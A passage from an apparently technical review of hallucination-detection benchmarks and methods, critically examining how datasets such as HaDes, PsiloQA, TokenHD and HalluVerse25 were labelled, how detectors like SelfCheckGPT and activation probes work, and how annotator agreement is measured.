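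The prompts may explain some of these failures. One example of a relation error in the prompts changes a prize "for his groundbreaking work" to a prize "by his groundbreaking work", which is ungrammatical rather than false. GPT-4 was therefore imitating a kind of edit that the annotators had to reject. The prompt for entity errors presents a false sentence as the correct version, in which Neil Armstrong lands on Mars.

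Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, added Hindi and worked with answers to questions and summaries of dialogues. They translated English texts with Google Translate, and native speakers removed the bad translations before a model inserted the errors. Each edited text should contain exactly one new claim. If $\mathcal{P}(y^*)$ is the set of claims in the original and $\mathcal{P}(\tilde{y})$ the set in the edited version, then

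$$\mathcal{P}(\tilde{y}) = (\mathcal{P}(y^*) \setminus \Delta^-) \cup \Delta^+, \qquad |\Delta^+| = 1, \qquad \Delta^+ \cap \mathcal{P}(y^*) = \emptyset$$

where $\Delta^-$ contains the claims that the edit removes or alters and $\Delta^+$ the new one. This only requires that the original doesn't support the new claim, which could still be true. Native speakers checked the results here as well. They rejected more edits in Turkish and Hindi than in English and Arabic, mainly because changes to relations often broke the grammar.

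The models tested on these two datasets see the original next to the edited version and only have to name the type of error. Their scores therefore don't show whether they would notice the error in ordinary text. On the English part of HalluVerse25, GPT-4o correctly named 99% of the entity errors but only 52% of the sentence errors, and it mislabeled most of the remaining sentence errors as entity errors.

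GPT-4o had the highest overall scores on both HalluVerse25 and Halluverse-M3. Both teams expected this because they had used GPT-4o to insert the errors (though the HalluVerse25 paper elsewhere names GPT-4). On English answers in Halluverse-M3, GPT-4o was only 1.5 points ahead of GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, so any advantage from having inserted the errors is either small or shared by GPT-4.1.

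### How often the inserted error is missing or wrong

For their HAD detectors, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o both to insert the errors and to check them. They started with correct outputs from existing datasets, covering tasks such as summaries, poems and school mathematics. GPT-4o wrote five altered versions of each output and checked each one against a list of criteria, such as whether it had marked the right span. It passed 82.3% of the altered versions.

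Human annotators passed only 66.4% of the candidates for HADTest, although GPT-4o had apparently approved them already. The rejected texts may still contain errors, because an item could fail for having the wrong type of error, and it passed only if both annotators accepted it. The annotators agreed on 80.6% of the items, which implies that they both rejected about 14% and disagreed about 19%. Nobody checked the roughly 90,000 training items in this way. If these fail at the same rate, about 30,000 of them break at least one of the rules.

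Filtering the training data with GPT-4o seems to have made little difference to the detector. Its F1 for identifying the type of hallucination was 76.3 with filtering and 75.7 without.

Xu and colleagues admit that inserted errors can't capture the full variety of natural ones. They argue that natural errors are costly to annotate and that a builder can't control how many of each type occur. This is a reasonable case for inserting errors into training data, but a weaker one for a test set, where the mix of errors should resemble what a detector will encounter in use.

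### Exact positions in code and tool output

Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built 74,285 examples for *Beyond Document Grounding*, half of them with inserted errors. Some are answers from a coding assistant. Others report the output of a developer tool, such as a failed test, or answer questions about research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia articles.

A model proposes each error as a pair of strings, the original and its replacement. A program then makes the replacement, so it knows the position of the error to the character. In the call `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for instance, the label covers only `set_active_device`, an invented function name. The program discards an edit if:

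- the original string does not occur exactly once in the answer
- the edit changes nothing or too much
- a supposedly invented name already appears in the evidence
- the new text contains a giveaway word such as "incorrect".

About half of the attempted edits to code pass these checks.

Kovács and colleagues also had to keep correct code from looking wrong. If an answer calls a real function defined in a file that the detector can't see, the detector can't distinguish it from an invented one. They therefore added the missing definitions to the context, along with documentation for outside libraries.

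A label that exactly marks the replaced string can still be wrong, because the string may include words that are not part of the error. The team reviewed all 2,038 code examples intended for testing, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to flag possible problems and making the final decisions themselves. They narrowed 235 spans, more than one in ten of the roughly 2,000 in the test set. They also reclassified five examples as clean and removed 23.

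The clean text can be wrong too. For code, the clean answer is the fix that solved a real problem in a software project, so it is probably sound. For the other kinds of text, a Qwen model wrote the clean answer from the evidence and then inserted the error. Any mistake the model made while writing the clean answer is labeled correct, so a detector that flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that the labels outside the code test set were checked only automatically.

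### PsiloQA: one model marks natural errors

PsiloQA covers 14 languages. Rykov and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a Wikipedia passage and writes three questions of increasing difficulty, with answers.
2. Smaller models, with between 135 million and 9 billion parameters, answer the questions without seeing the passage.
3. GPT-4o compares each model's answer with the passage and with its own answer. It copies out the model's answer and puts tags around the words that are inconsistent with them.
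4. A program removes items with broken tags or inaccurate copies. Another language model removes subjective questions, refusals, and questions that make no sense without the passage.

In one example, the passage states that the lithographer Lillian Richter was born in 1915, and a model answered 1932. The filters in the last step removed 6,575 items.

The errors are natural but far more common than in ordinary use. About 78% of the training answers contain at least one marked span, because small models had to answer obscure questions from memory. Some marked details may be true, because GPT-4o was instructed to mark new information on the question's topic as well as contradictions, and a short passage leaves out a lot.

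To check the labels, three people marked errors in 100 of the English test answers. Rykov and colleagues measured agreement as the number of characters that both sides marked, divided by the number that at least one side marked. Agreement averaged 76.8% between pairs of people and was 71.0% between GPT-4o and the three people's combined marks. Rykov and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable annotator. The two figures are not quite comparable because the combined marks include every character that any of the three people marked.

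The check covered only English, and a model that labels one kind of text well may do poorly on another. ANAH-v2, a 2024 model built to annotate hallucinations in answers to questions, labeled about 81% of HaluEval's question-answering items correctly. When Xu and colleagues ran it on HaluEval's dialogues, summaries and general responses, it scored between 57% and 60%, and it scored 55% on HADTest. Part of the drop comes from their scoring, which gave half credit whenever ANAH-v2 called a text unverifiable or found no facts in it.

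For the other languages, Rykov and colleagues point to results on Mu-SHROOM, which people labeled. In most languages, a detector trained on all of PsiloQA did better on Mu-SHROOM than detectors trained on one language each. In English, they also compared PsiloQA with RAGTruth as training data for the same small model. The model's marks had a 58.5% overlap with the human marks in Mu-SHROOM after training on PsiloQA, and 40.3% after training on RAGTruth's answers.

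This is good evidence that GPT-4o's labels contain useful information, but it doesn't show they are better than human labels. PsiloQA has more than four times as many English examples as RAGTruth's question-answering part. Its answers also come from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, and both datasets use short questions based on Wikipedia. On FAVABench, which is less similar, the two versions of the detector scored almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5%.

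### TokenHD: several models mark and vote

Rykov and colleagues call their reliance on a single model a weakness and suggest combining several. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) combine several models in TokenHD, a method described in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They apply it mainly to mathematics, where they count wrong calculations and faulty reasoning as hallucinations.

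GPT-4o-mini writes two solutions to each problem. Four other models (o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) act as critics and list the fragments they label as wrong. The critics often change the formatting or wording, so only 64% of their fragments appeared exactly in the solution. Having o4-mini search for the matching text in up to three rounds raised the share to 98%.

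Each token $i$ then gets a label for each critique. Let $a_i^{(k,c)}$ be 1 if the token overlaps a fragment from critique $c$ by critic $k$, and 0 otherwise. Every critic reviews the solution $C$ times, and the average is

$$\bar a_i^{(k)} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} a_i^{(k,c)}$$

The final training label is a weighted average over the critics:

$$\bar a_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\bar a_i^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

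Min and colleagues choose the weights on a small validation set that has reference labels $s_i$ from stronger models. For solutions with $n$ tokens, they minimise the mean squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(s_i - \sum_k w_k\,\bar a_i^{(k)}\Big)^2\right]$$

With equal weights, the combined labels had an F1 of 60.2 against the stronger models' labels. With the fitted weights, it was 78.2.

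The fitted weights are about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ-32B and almost zero for the fourth critic. A token that o4-mini marks in every critique therefore gets a label of at least 0.6, while the other three critics together can't raise a label above 0.4. At a cut-off of 0.5, they can change the outcome only when o4-mini marks a token in some critiques but not others. Even so, a detector trained on the combined labels did better than one trained on o4-mini's labels alone, perhaps because training uses the fractional labels and not just whether they exceed the cut-off.

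Before training, Min and colleagues removed solutions that had a wrong final answer but no marked error, and those in which no token's label reached 0.5. About 49,000 solutions remained. The detector is a Qwen3 model with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, which gives each token a probability $\hat s_i$ of being hallucinated. Its loss for one token is

$$\ell_i = -\big[\,p\,\bar a_i \log \hat s_i + q\,(1-\bar a_i)\log(1-\hat s_i)\,\big]$$

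where $q$ is the share of the solution's tokens with a label above a threshold and $p$ is the share at or below it. If 5% of the tokens are above it, $p$ is 0.95 and $q$ is 0.05. A clearly hallucinated token then has 19 times the weight of a clearly correct one, which makes up for there being 19 times as many correct tokens.

For a solution without errors, $q$ and every $\bar a_i$ are 0, so this formula gives a loss of 0 whatever the detector predicts, and the detector learns nothing from that solution. Yet Min and colleagues deliberately added some error-free solutions to the training data, so perhaps their code calculates the shares over more than one solution at a time.

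The test labels are the average of marks from two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. The table gives two scores on Math-500, a set of mathematics problems. The first is the token-level F1 on solutions with errors, and the second is the share of tokens in correct solutions that the model left unflagged.

| Model | Role | F1, solutions with errors | Unflagged, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Test labeller | 86.7 | 99.7 |
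| o3 | Test labeller | 82.0 | 99.9 |
| o4-mini | Critic | 71.4 | 99.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Critic | 55.1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Critic | 46.6 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 49.5 | 99.8 |
| TokenHD-0.6B | Trained detector | 63.6 | 94.8 |
| TokenHD-8B | Trained detector | 64.6 | 98.7 |

GPT-5 and o3 score below 100 because their labels sometimes differ and the test label is a compromise between them. The smallest detector has nearly the same F1 as the largest but wrongly flags four times as many tokens in correct solutions. Both detectors beat three of the four critics whose labels they were trained on.

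The paper also reports an F1 of 60.7 for TokenHD-8B on the same benchmark with the same cut-offs, in a test of whether the choice of cut-off matters. Moving the cut-offs changed that score by about one point at most, so the unexplained four-point difference between the two results is the larger concern.

### Does a good score only mean agreement with the labeller?

If GPT-5 and o3 both miss a mistake, a detector loses precision for flagging it and isn't penalized for failing to flag it. PsiloQA is more vulnerable to this problem because GPT-4o labelled both its training and its test data. A detector can score well on the test set by learning to reproduce GPT-4o's labelling patterns, including its errors.

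Min and colleagues reply that they used different models for training and testing, so the detector can't simply copy the test labeller. This helps, but the separation is incomplete because they fitted the critics' weights to the stronger models' labels. The critic with the most weight, o4-mini, and both test labellers are also all OpenAI models, so they may well miss some of the same errors.

Human raters also scored the test labels for accuracy and completeness, giving an average of 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. But they judged finished labels, with help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than marking the solutions from scratch. It is easier to confirm a marked error than to notice one that nobody marked.

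A better test is whether the detector helps with problems that have known answers, because the results can be scored without GPT-5's judgment. Min and colleagues took Math-500 problems that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong, generated ten new solutions to each and used TokenHD-8B to choose one. The chosen solution was correct 35.2% of the time, compared with 25.8% for picking the most common answer. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 236, which would mean 83 correct choices with the detector and 61 with the most common answer.

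The best selection method, however, used only the lowest token hallucination score in each solution, so its success is little evidence that TokenHD can locate errors. A second experiment tested this more directly by showing GPT-4o-mini the suspected errors and asking it to try again. It corrected 47 of 236 solutions (19.9%), compared with 40 (16.9%) when told only that its answer was wrong. This difference could easily be due to chance. When shown the errors that GPT-5 and o3 had marked, it corrected only 48.

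## Labelling and detecting with or without a reference

Models answered PsiloQA's questions without a source text, but GPT-4o had a Wikipedia passage when it labelled their answers. Whether such a dataset is "reference-free" therefore depends on the step being described. The term has also caused confusion about HaDes. Liu and colleagues put "reference-free" in the title of their paper, while *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals* (Kumar, 2025) criticises HaDes for depending on reference comparisons. Both descriptions are accurate, because the HaDes labellers had a reference that the detectors don't have.

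The term conflates three questions: whether the model that wrote the text had a source, whether the labeller had a reference, and whether the detector gets one. The table gives the answers for six datasets, along with what the labels are about.

| Dataset | Source for the writing model | Reference for the labeller | Reference for the detector | Truth or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaDes | None, only the surrounding text | Original passage | None | Agreement with the original, as a stand-in for truth |
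| FactCHD | Known facts or an already labelled claim | The same facts or claim, plus web searches in the final check | None supplied | Truth |
| RAGTruth | Passages, business record or article | The same source | The same source | Support |
| Mu-SHROOM | None | Wikipedia | None supplied | Support in the definition, truth in the instructions |
| FAVABench | None | Web pages | None supplied | Truth |
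| PsiloQA | None | Wikipedia passage and GPT-4o's own answer | Passage available, but optional | Support |

RAGTruth is the only one of the six benchmarks in which the model, the labeller and the detector all work from the same text, so the detector has all the information it needs to reproduce the labels. HaDes doesn't give the detector the original text, so the detector has to rely on its own knowledge or guess.

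Detectors can work very differently when a benchmark supplies no reference. In the Mu-SHROOM competition, *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) relied on a language model's uncertainty, while *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* first retrieved text about the question. *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) also used outside knowledge, and a small experiment in that paper suggests that this knowledge mattered. According to ODESIA's catalogue entry for the dataset, *mu shroom 2025 es* (2025), the URLs of the Wikipedia pages the annotators used are public. Anyone can therefore give a detector the same page the annotators used, so a Mu-SHROOM score means little unless the reader knows what the detector could look up.

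### What the HaDes labellers saw

In the pilot with GPT-3 text, the annotators had no original text to compare it with and struggled to agree. Liu and colleagues wanted to keep only cases with a consensus, so this method would have produced a small dataset.

When they switched to Wikipedia passages, they showed each judge the original next to the altered version, with the replacement highlighted, and asked whether the two phrases were consistent in that context. This is much easier than judging whether a statement is true, because a judge who has never heard of Afonso II can still notice that "Urraca" has replaced "Dulce".

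The disadvantage is that a replacement can differ from the original and still be true. Suppose the original calls Afonso II "the son of Sancho" and BERT changes the name to "Dulce". The new sentence is also correct, because Sancho was his father and Dulce his mother, but a judge who compares the two names could reasonably mark it as a hallucination. A detector that uses accurate information about the family would accept the sentence and be scored as wrong.

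Something similar may have happened in a published example. The original sentence was about a meeting on drug and alcohol problems among a community's teenagers. BERT replaced the teenagers with "many", so the problems affected "many in their community". The judges labelled this a hallucination, and Liu and colleagues list it as incoherence or odd word choice, but the new sentence reads well enough and may be true.

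Nobody seems to have counted such cases. The instructions asked about facts and coherence as well as identical meaning, so some judges may have accepted replacements they knew to be true. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of the hallucination labels against other sources.

### Why use a reference

Other people can check a label that is based on a reference. If two annotators disagree about whether a restaurant's record mentions delivery, a third can read the record. Without a reference, annotators rely on what they remember or can find, which may be different for someone who repeats the work a year later.

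Labels about support also suit systems that answer from retrieved documents. Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluciNot* that users supply these documents because they are newer or more specific than what the model learned in training, and that companies often have a regulatory duty to keep to the documentation. For example, a bank's chatbot should give the fee in the bank's current price list, even if the model learned a different fee in training.

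Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that, in question answering, a check for unfaithful content also catches factual errors if the context is accurate. This follows from the definitions, since an accurate context can't support a false statement. But the check also flags true statements that the context leaves out, and when the context is wrong, it misses false statements that the context supports.

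Labelling can be slow even with a reference. The contexts in TRIVIA+, a dataset by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. An annotator needs to find only one passage to confirm that a claim is supported, but has to read the whole context to be sure that a claim is missing from it.

### Why judge truth directly

Many questions come without a source. Liu and colleagues note that finding a suitable reference can be as hard as writing a correct answer. A chatbot that answers in real time may also have no time to search for one.

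A source can also be incomplete. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, observe that a fact-checker can only assess facts against what its database contains. HalluEntity has this problem when a biography mentions a true detail that the person's Wikipedia page omits.

Sources can also be wrong. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. Bang and colleagues call this a hallucination, which is fair because the user asked what the document says. But if a user had simply asked where the Games were held, and a search system had retrieved the same document, an annotator checking only whether the document supports the answer would mark Paris, the correct answer, as an error.

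### A separate label for general knowledge

Paudel and colleagues introduced HDMBench, a dataset that is meant to account for both support and truth. It has three labels: supported by the context, supported by general knowledge but not by the context, and hallucinated.

Their example is a response about the band Metallica. The context lists the members, with Lars Ulrich as the drummer, but doesn't mention where the band is from. The response says that Metallica comes from the USA and that Ulrich is a guitarist. Both claims would fail a strict test of support. With the extra label, the American origin counts as general knowledge and only the claim about Ulrich is a hallucination. If the response had said the band was from Canada, that claim would have failed both tests.

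Paudel and colleagues built the dataset from about 50,000 texts, including web passages and companies' support tickets. Several open models answered questions about them, often with instructions to hallucinate subtly or to mention common knowledge. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, then gave every sentence a probability for each of the three labels and marked the relevant phrases. People checked a subset.

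DeepSeek R1 had the passage as a reference when it judged support by the context, but it seems to have had only its own memory when it judged general knowledge. Readers can check the first kind of label against the passage, but for the second the dataset provides only the model's stated reasoning.

It is also unclear how well known a fact must be to count as correct. When Paudel and colleagues tested other models on this task, their prompt asked for the answer "Incorrect" if a sentence was wrong, obscure or disputed. A model following the prompt could therefore reject the true statement that Afonso II's mother was Dulce of Barcelona, because it is not widely known.

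Companies also have difficulty with true statements that appear neither in the context nor in public sources, such as those about internal policy. Paudel and colleagues give these a separate category in their taxonomy, but HDMBench doesn't test it. They suggest training the detector further on the company's documents.

### Why HalluLens separates hallucination from factuality

HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, measures hallucination against the user's input and the model's training data rather than facts about the world, so a controversial statement isn't a hallucination if something in the training data supports it.

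Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from factuality because they need different remedies. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will hallucinate less, but it won't gain any knowledge. Giving it current documents can correct outdated answers. In one example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a bookshop in Hong Kong that doesn't exist, and the model praises its unique collections. No document would have helped here, and the model should have said it had no information about the shop.

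The distinction makes little difference to someone relying on the answer. An answer given in late 2024 that names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host misleads the user even if the model's training data ended in 2023. But the distinction is useful for judging detectors that don't look anything up. Such a detector might detect that a model is making up a bookshop, but it is much less likely to detect that the model's knowledge is out of date, because nothing in the model conflicts with the answer.

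### Comparing several answers

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al.) samples several answers to the same question from a model and checks whether they disagree. The answers should agree on a fact the model has learned, while made-up details should change from one answer to the next. For example, a model will almost always complete "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", but it could complete "John Smith is a" in many ways.

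The method takes the response to be checked and generates $N$ further responses to the same request, with some randomness. Manakul and colleagues used 20. They tried five ways of comparing the texts, including one that asks a language model whether a given sample supports a sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The hallucination score of sentence $i$ is the average over the samples:

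$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If the response names Urraca as the mother of Afonso II, and 12 of 20 further responses name Dulce while 8 repeat Urraca, the sentence gets a score of 0.6.

The method needs neither a database nor access to the model's probabilities, so it works with models available only through a chat window. But it is slow. Checking one GPT-3 passage from the paper's test set, which has about eight sentences, requires generating 20 new passages and asking about 160 yes-or-no questions. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to single facts instead of whole sentences.

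A method can detect errors without a reference, but measuring its accuracy requires some outside judgement of what is true. To test SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues had people label 1,908 sentences, 73% of which were judged at least partly inaccurate.

### Variance in token probability

Kumar also generates several responses, but compares the probabilities of their tokens instead of their meanings. If $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability that the model gave to the token at position $t$ of response $i$, and $\mu_t$ is the mean of the logarithms at that position, the score is

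$$\mathrm{Var}_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log p_t^{(i)} - \mu_t\right)^2$$

Kumar uses three responses and flags a token if the variance exceeds 0.5.

The variance doesn't quite measure uncertainty. Suppose three responses are identical up to the mother's name, and the model gives Urraca and Dulce a probability of 0.5 each. The log-probability is the same whichever name is generated, so the variance is zero, even though the model is evenly split between the two. If one name instead has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the less likely name appears in one of the three responses, the variance is about 1.07 and the method flags the position. Once responses differ in wording, the same position can also hold unrelated words, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

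Kumar tried the method on 100 questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. It flagged 72% of the tokens from GPT-Neo, a very small model, and 27% of those from the larger Mistral 7B. Kumar calls these figures hallucination rates and concludes that larger models are more reliable, but there were no labels to check how many of the flags were right. A model that gave the same unsupported answer three times would get a low rate.

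Kumar also reports a rate of about 60% for Mistral with one response. This doesn't fit the formula, because a single response always has a variance of zero and the method should therefore flag nothing. Kumar acknowledges that the method works poorly on short or predictable outputs, where the variance is low whether or not the content is true.

### Mistakes that a model repeats

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Urraca was the mother of Afonso II and gives her name a probability of 0.98 every time. All 20 samples then support the sentence, so SelfCheckGPT gives it a score of 0. The probabilities also barely change, so their variance is close to zero. Both methods therefore score the mistake as they would a well-known fact.

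Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all mean the same as the original. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied between samples, mixing each kind with correct answers. The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
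|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Model's own verdict on its answer | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread over the groups. Because Tan and colleagues selected wrong answers that never varied, its fall to about chance is almost a direct result of the selection. The drop for the other detectors is more informative, because they don't compare samples.

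Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this also holds for current models, which are much stronger than those studied, sampling-based methods will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

A model may also give a wrong answer to an ordinary prompt with high certainty, even though it can produce the correct one. *HACK* (2025) looks for such cases. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found high-certainty hallucinations, and reports that existing ways of reducing hallucinations did little against them. In such cases, repeating the prompt would probably produce the same mistake, but rewording it might produce the right answer.

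A second model helps detect errors because different models tend to make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues ran the answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its score with the score from the original model's activations. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checked the answers of a 7-billion one, the combination that did best on the validation data gave no weight to the smaller model's activations, so the larger model in effect served as a reference, though not one that a person could read.

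### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations while a model was still writing. Their simplest probe takes the activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ for token $i$ from a layer near the end of the model and computes

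$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. This adds almost nothing to the cost of writing the text. An entity's score is the highest probability of any of its tokens, because the error may be in only one of them. In "born in 2002", for instance, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong.

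The probe runs without a reference, but its training labels were made using one. Claude Sonnet 4 searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Obeso and colleagues treated the last two labels as hallucinations, so a real but obscure citation could count as made up.

A person who independently searched the web agreed with 84% of these labels in a sample of 50. In Wikipedia passages with inserted errors, the labelling process caught 729 of 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The test labels for long answers came from the same process, so a detector that was always right would still be marked wrong wherever a label is wrong.

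For long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also adjusted the model itself reached 0.90. The advantage was less clear on short trivia answers, where the simple probe for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 and a measure based on the entropy of the model's predictions scored 0.94.

A probe trained on one model also worked on text generated by another, with AUC only about 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Because the probe uses activations from a different model processing the text, it can't just be detecting the uncertainty of the model that generated it. Those activations presumably reflect whether the text fits what the processing model has learned. If so, false information that this model learned in training would remain hard to detect, which is consistent with the weaker probe results on self-consistent errors.

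Obeso and colleagues don't consider the method ready for practical use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the correct entities, their best probes catch about 70% of the hallucinated ones. They also warn about statements that connect real entities incorrectly. The answer that calls Urraca of Castile the mother of Afonso II contains no invented name, but she was his wife.

### Adding a reference afterwards

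A FactCHD detector scored much higher when it was given the underlying facts. PsiloQA seems to offer a similar comparison, because Rykov and colleagues tested some detectors with the Wikipedia passage and others without it. On the English answers, the best method without the passage was Focus, which adjusts each token's uncertainty for that of earlier tokens. Its average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 63.6, while mmBERT, a small model that had the passage, reached 84.9.

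But mmBERT was also trained on PsiloQA, whose labels all come from GPT-4o. LettuceDetect had the passage but was trained on RAGTruth, and it scored only 54.2. A method in which GPT-4o checked separate facts against the passage scored 62.4, slightly below Focus. So much of mmBERT's lead seems to come from learning how GPT-4o marks errors in this dataset. We can't tell from this comparison how much the passage contributed.

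Huang and Lane went further and changed the task for existing datasets. They added text retrieved by GPT-5 to the 567 SHAM-Bench records from FAVABench, HalluEntity and Mu-SHROOM, about 9% of the benchmark, because several of the detectors they wanted to test require a context.

A detector for these records no longer needs prior knowledge of the facts, because it can compare the response with the retrieved text. But the labels still come from the original datasets, whose annotators used other sources. Suppose a Mu-SHROOM annotator confirmed on Wikipedia that Afonso II became king in 1211, but the text GPT-5 retrieved covers only his parents. A detector that follows its instructions will flag the date as unsupported, and the script will count this as a false alarm. The opposite can happen in FAVABench, where annotators marked some statements because they could find no evidence for them. If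 GPT-5 found evidence for such a statement, a detector that accepts it will be scored as missing an error.

Using the annotators' own sources would avoid part of this mismatch. This should be possible for Mu-SHROOM, whose page addresses are public, and for HalluEntity, which used the person's Wikipedia page as the reference. Both would need the version of the page from the time of labelling.

Huang and Lane left out detectors that need access to the model that wrote the response, including those based on activations or repeated sampling, but they invite other researchers to submit results for them. Such results will be difficult to produce for HalluEntity because ChatGPT wrote all of the biographies in 2023 or earlier, and OpenAI has never given outsiders access to ChatGPT's activations. A probe would have to use activations from a different model processing the biographies, as in the cross-model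 tests by Obeso and colleagues.

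## How far annotators agree and how reliable the labels are

Annotators can misread a source or overlook an error, so researchers usually have a second person label some of the same items and compare the labels. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, two people independently judged whether each of 300 short answers contained a factual error, and they agreed on 90.3% of them.

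Some of this agreement is luck. Each person called roughly half of the answers hallucinated, so they would have agreed on about half of them even by judging at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is $(0.903 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5)$, or about 0.81. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

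Correcting for chance agreement matters most when hallucinations are rare. Two annotators who each marked a random 4% of a response's words would agree on 92.3% of the words ($0.96^2 + 0.04^2$), because both would leave most words unmarked. An observed agreement of 90.3% would then give a kappa of −0.26.

For HADTest, Xu and colleagues reported only raw agreement, which was 80.6%. Of the candidates, 66.4% were accepted by both annotators, so each annotator accepted about 76% on average. At that rate they would agree on about 64% by chance, which makes kappa only about 0.47.

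Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also works when the number of annotators varies from item to item.

### What the reported figures measure

| Dataset | What the annotators decided | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaDes | Whether a replacement is consistent with the original phrase | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.87 |
| FactCHD | Whether a short answer, its label and its explanation are sound | Fleiss' kappa | 0.858 |
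| *The Labeling Problem* | Whether a short answer contains a factual error | Cohen's kappa | 0.808 |
| HalluVerse25 | Which type of error an edit introduced, if any | Cohen's kappa | 0.72 to 0.81 |
| FaithBench | How serious the worst addition to a summary is (three levels) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 |
| HADTest | Whether an inserted error meets a list of criteria | Cohen's kappa, estimated | 0.47 |
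| TRIVIA+ | Whether a source text, often a long one, supports an answer | Fleiss' kappa | 0.46 |

Agreement is highest on short or altered items. HaDes annotators, for example, only had to compare two phrases. If the HaDes team calculated alpha after dropping the 14% of cases without a consensus, that would have raised it further.

Chen, Song and colleagues calculated FactCHD's kappa on the test items remaining after annotators rejected 258. Excluding those items probably raised kappa only slightly. Even if the annotators had split two to one on every rejected item, including them would lower kappa only to about 0.82, assuming the annotators judged half of the answers false. The short answers and the written explanation accompanying each label probably raised kappa more.

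For HalluVerse25, Abdaljalil and colleagues report a kappa of 0.748 for English, 0.719 for Arabic and 0.805 for Turkish. Two annotators who both notice an error but assign it different types count as disagreeing, so these figures are a poor measure of how well people notice errors.

Alpha for FaithBench falls as the calculation includes more borderline cases. Bao and colleagues report 0.748 for the two clearest classes, "consistent" and "unwanted". It drops to 0.679 when they group benign additions with consistent summaries, and to 0.58 when they add "questionable" as a third class.

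These numbers therefore aren't a sound basis for ranking the annotators' care. SHEEP, a dataset of answers to questions about pictures, is a more direct test because the same annotators judged several kinds of text. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected 18,400 answers from five models that can read images, and 1,600 answers with mistakes that people had invented. The writers had to include one type of mistake per answer and make sure a reader could find it by looking at the picture.

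Three annotators judged each answer. Their agreement on whether it contained any hallucination, measured by alpha, was 0.41 for randomly chosen model answers and 0.57 for human-written ones. Mickus and colleagues used a version of alpha that sets chance agreement at one half, so two annotators gave the same verdict 70.5% of the time on the model answers and 78.5% on the human-written ones. Agreement was higher on the human-written answers because their mistakes were easier to agree on, not because the annotators were more careful.

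Researchers also describe these statistics inconsistently. Chen, Song and colleagues call 0.858 "substantial" agreement, while Abdaljalil and colleagues call 0.805 "perfect".

### TRIVIA+: up to six votes on a sentence

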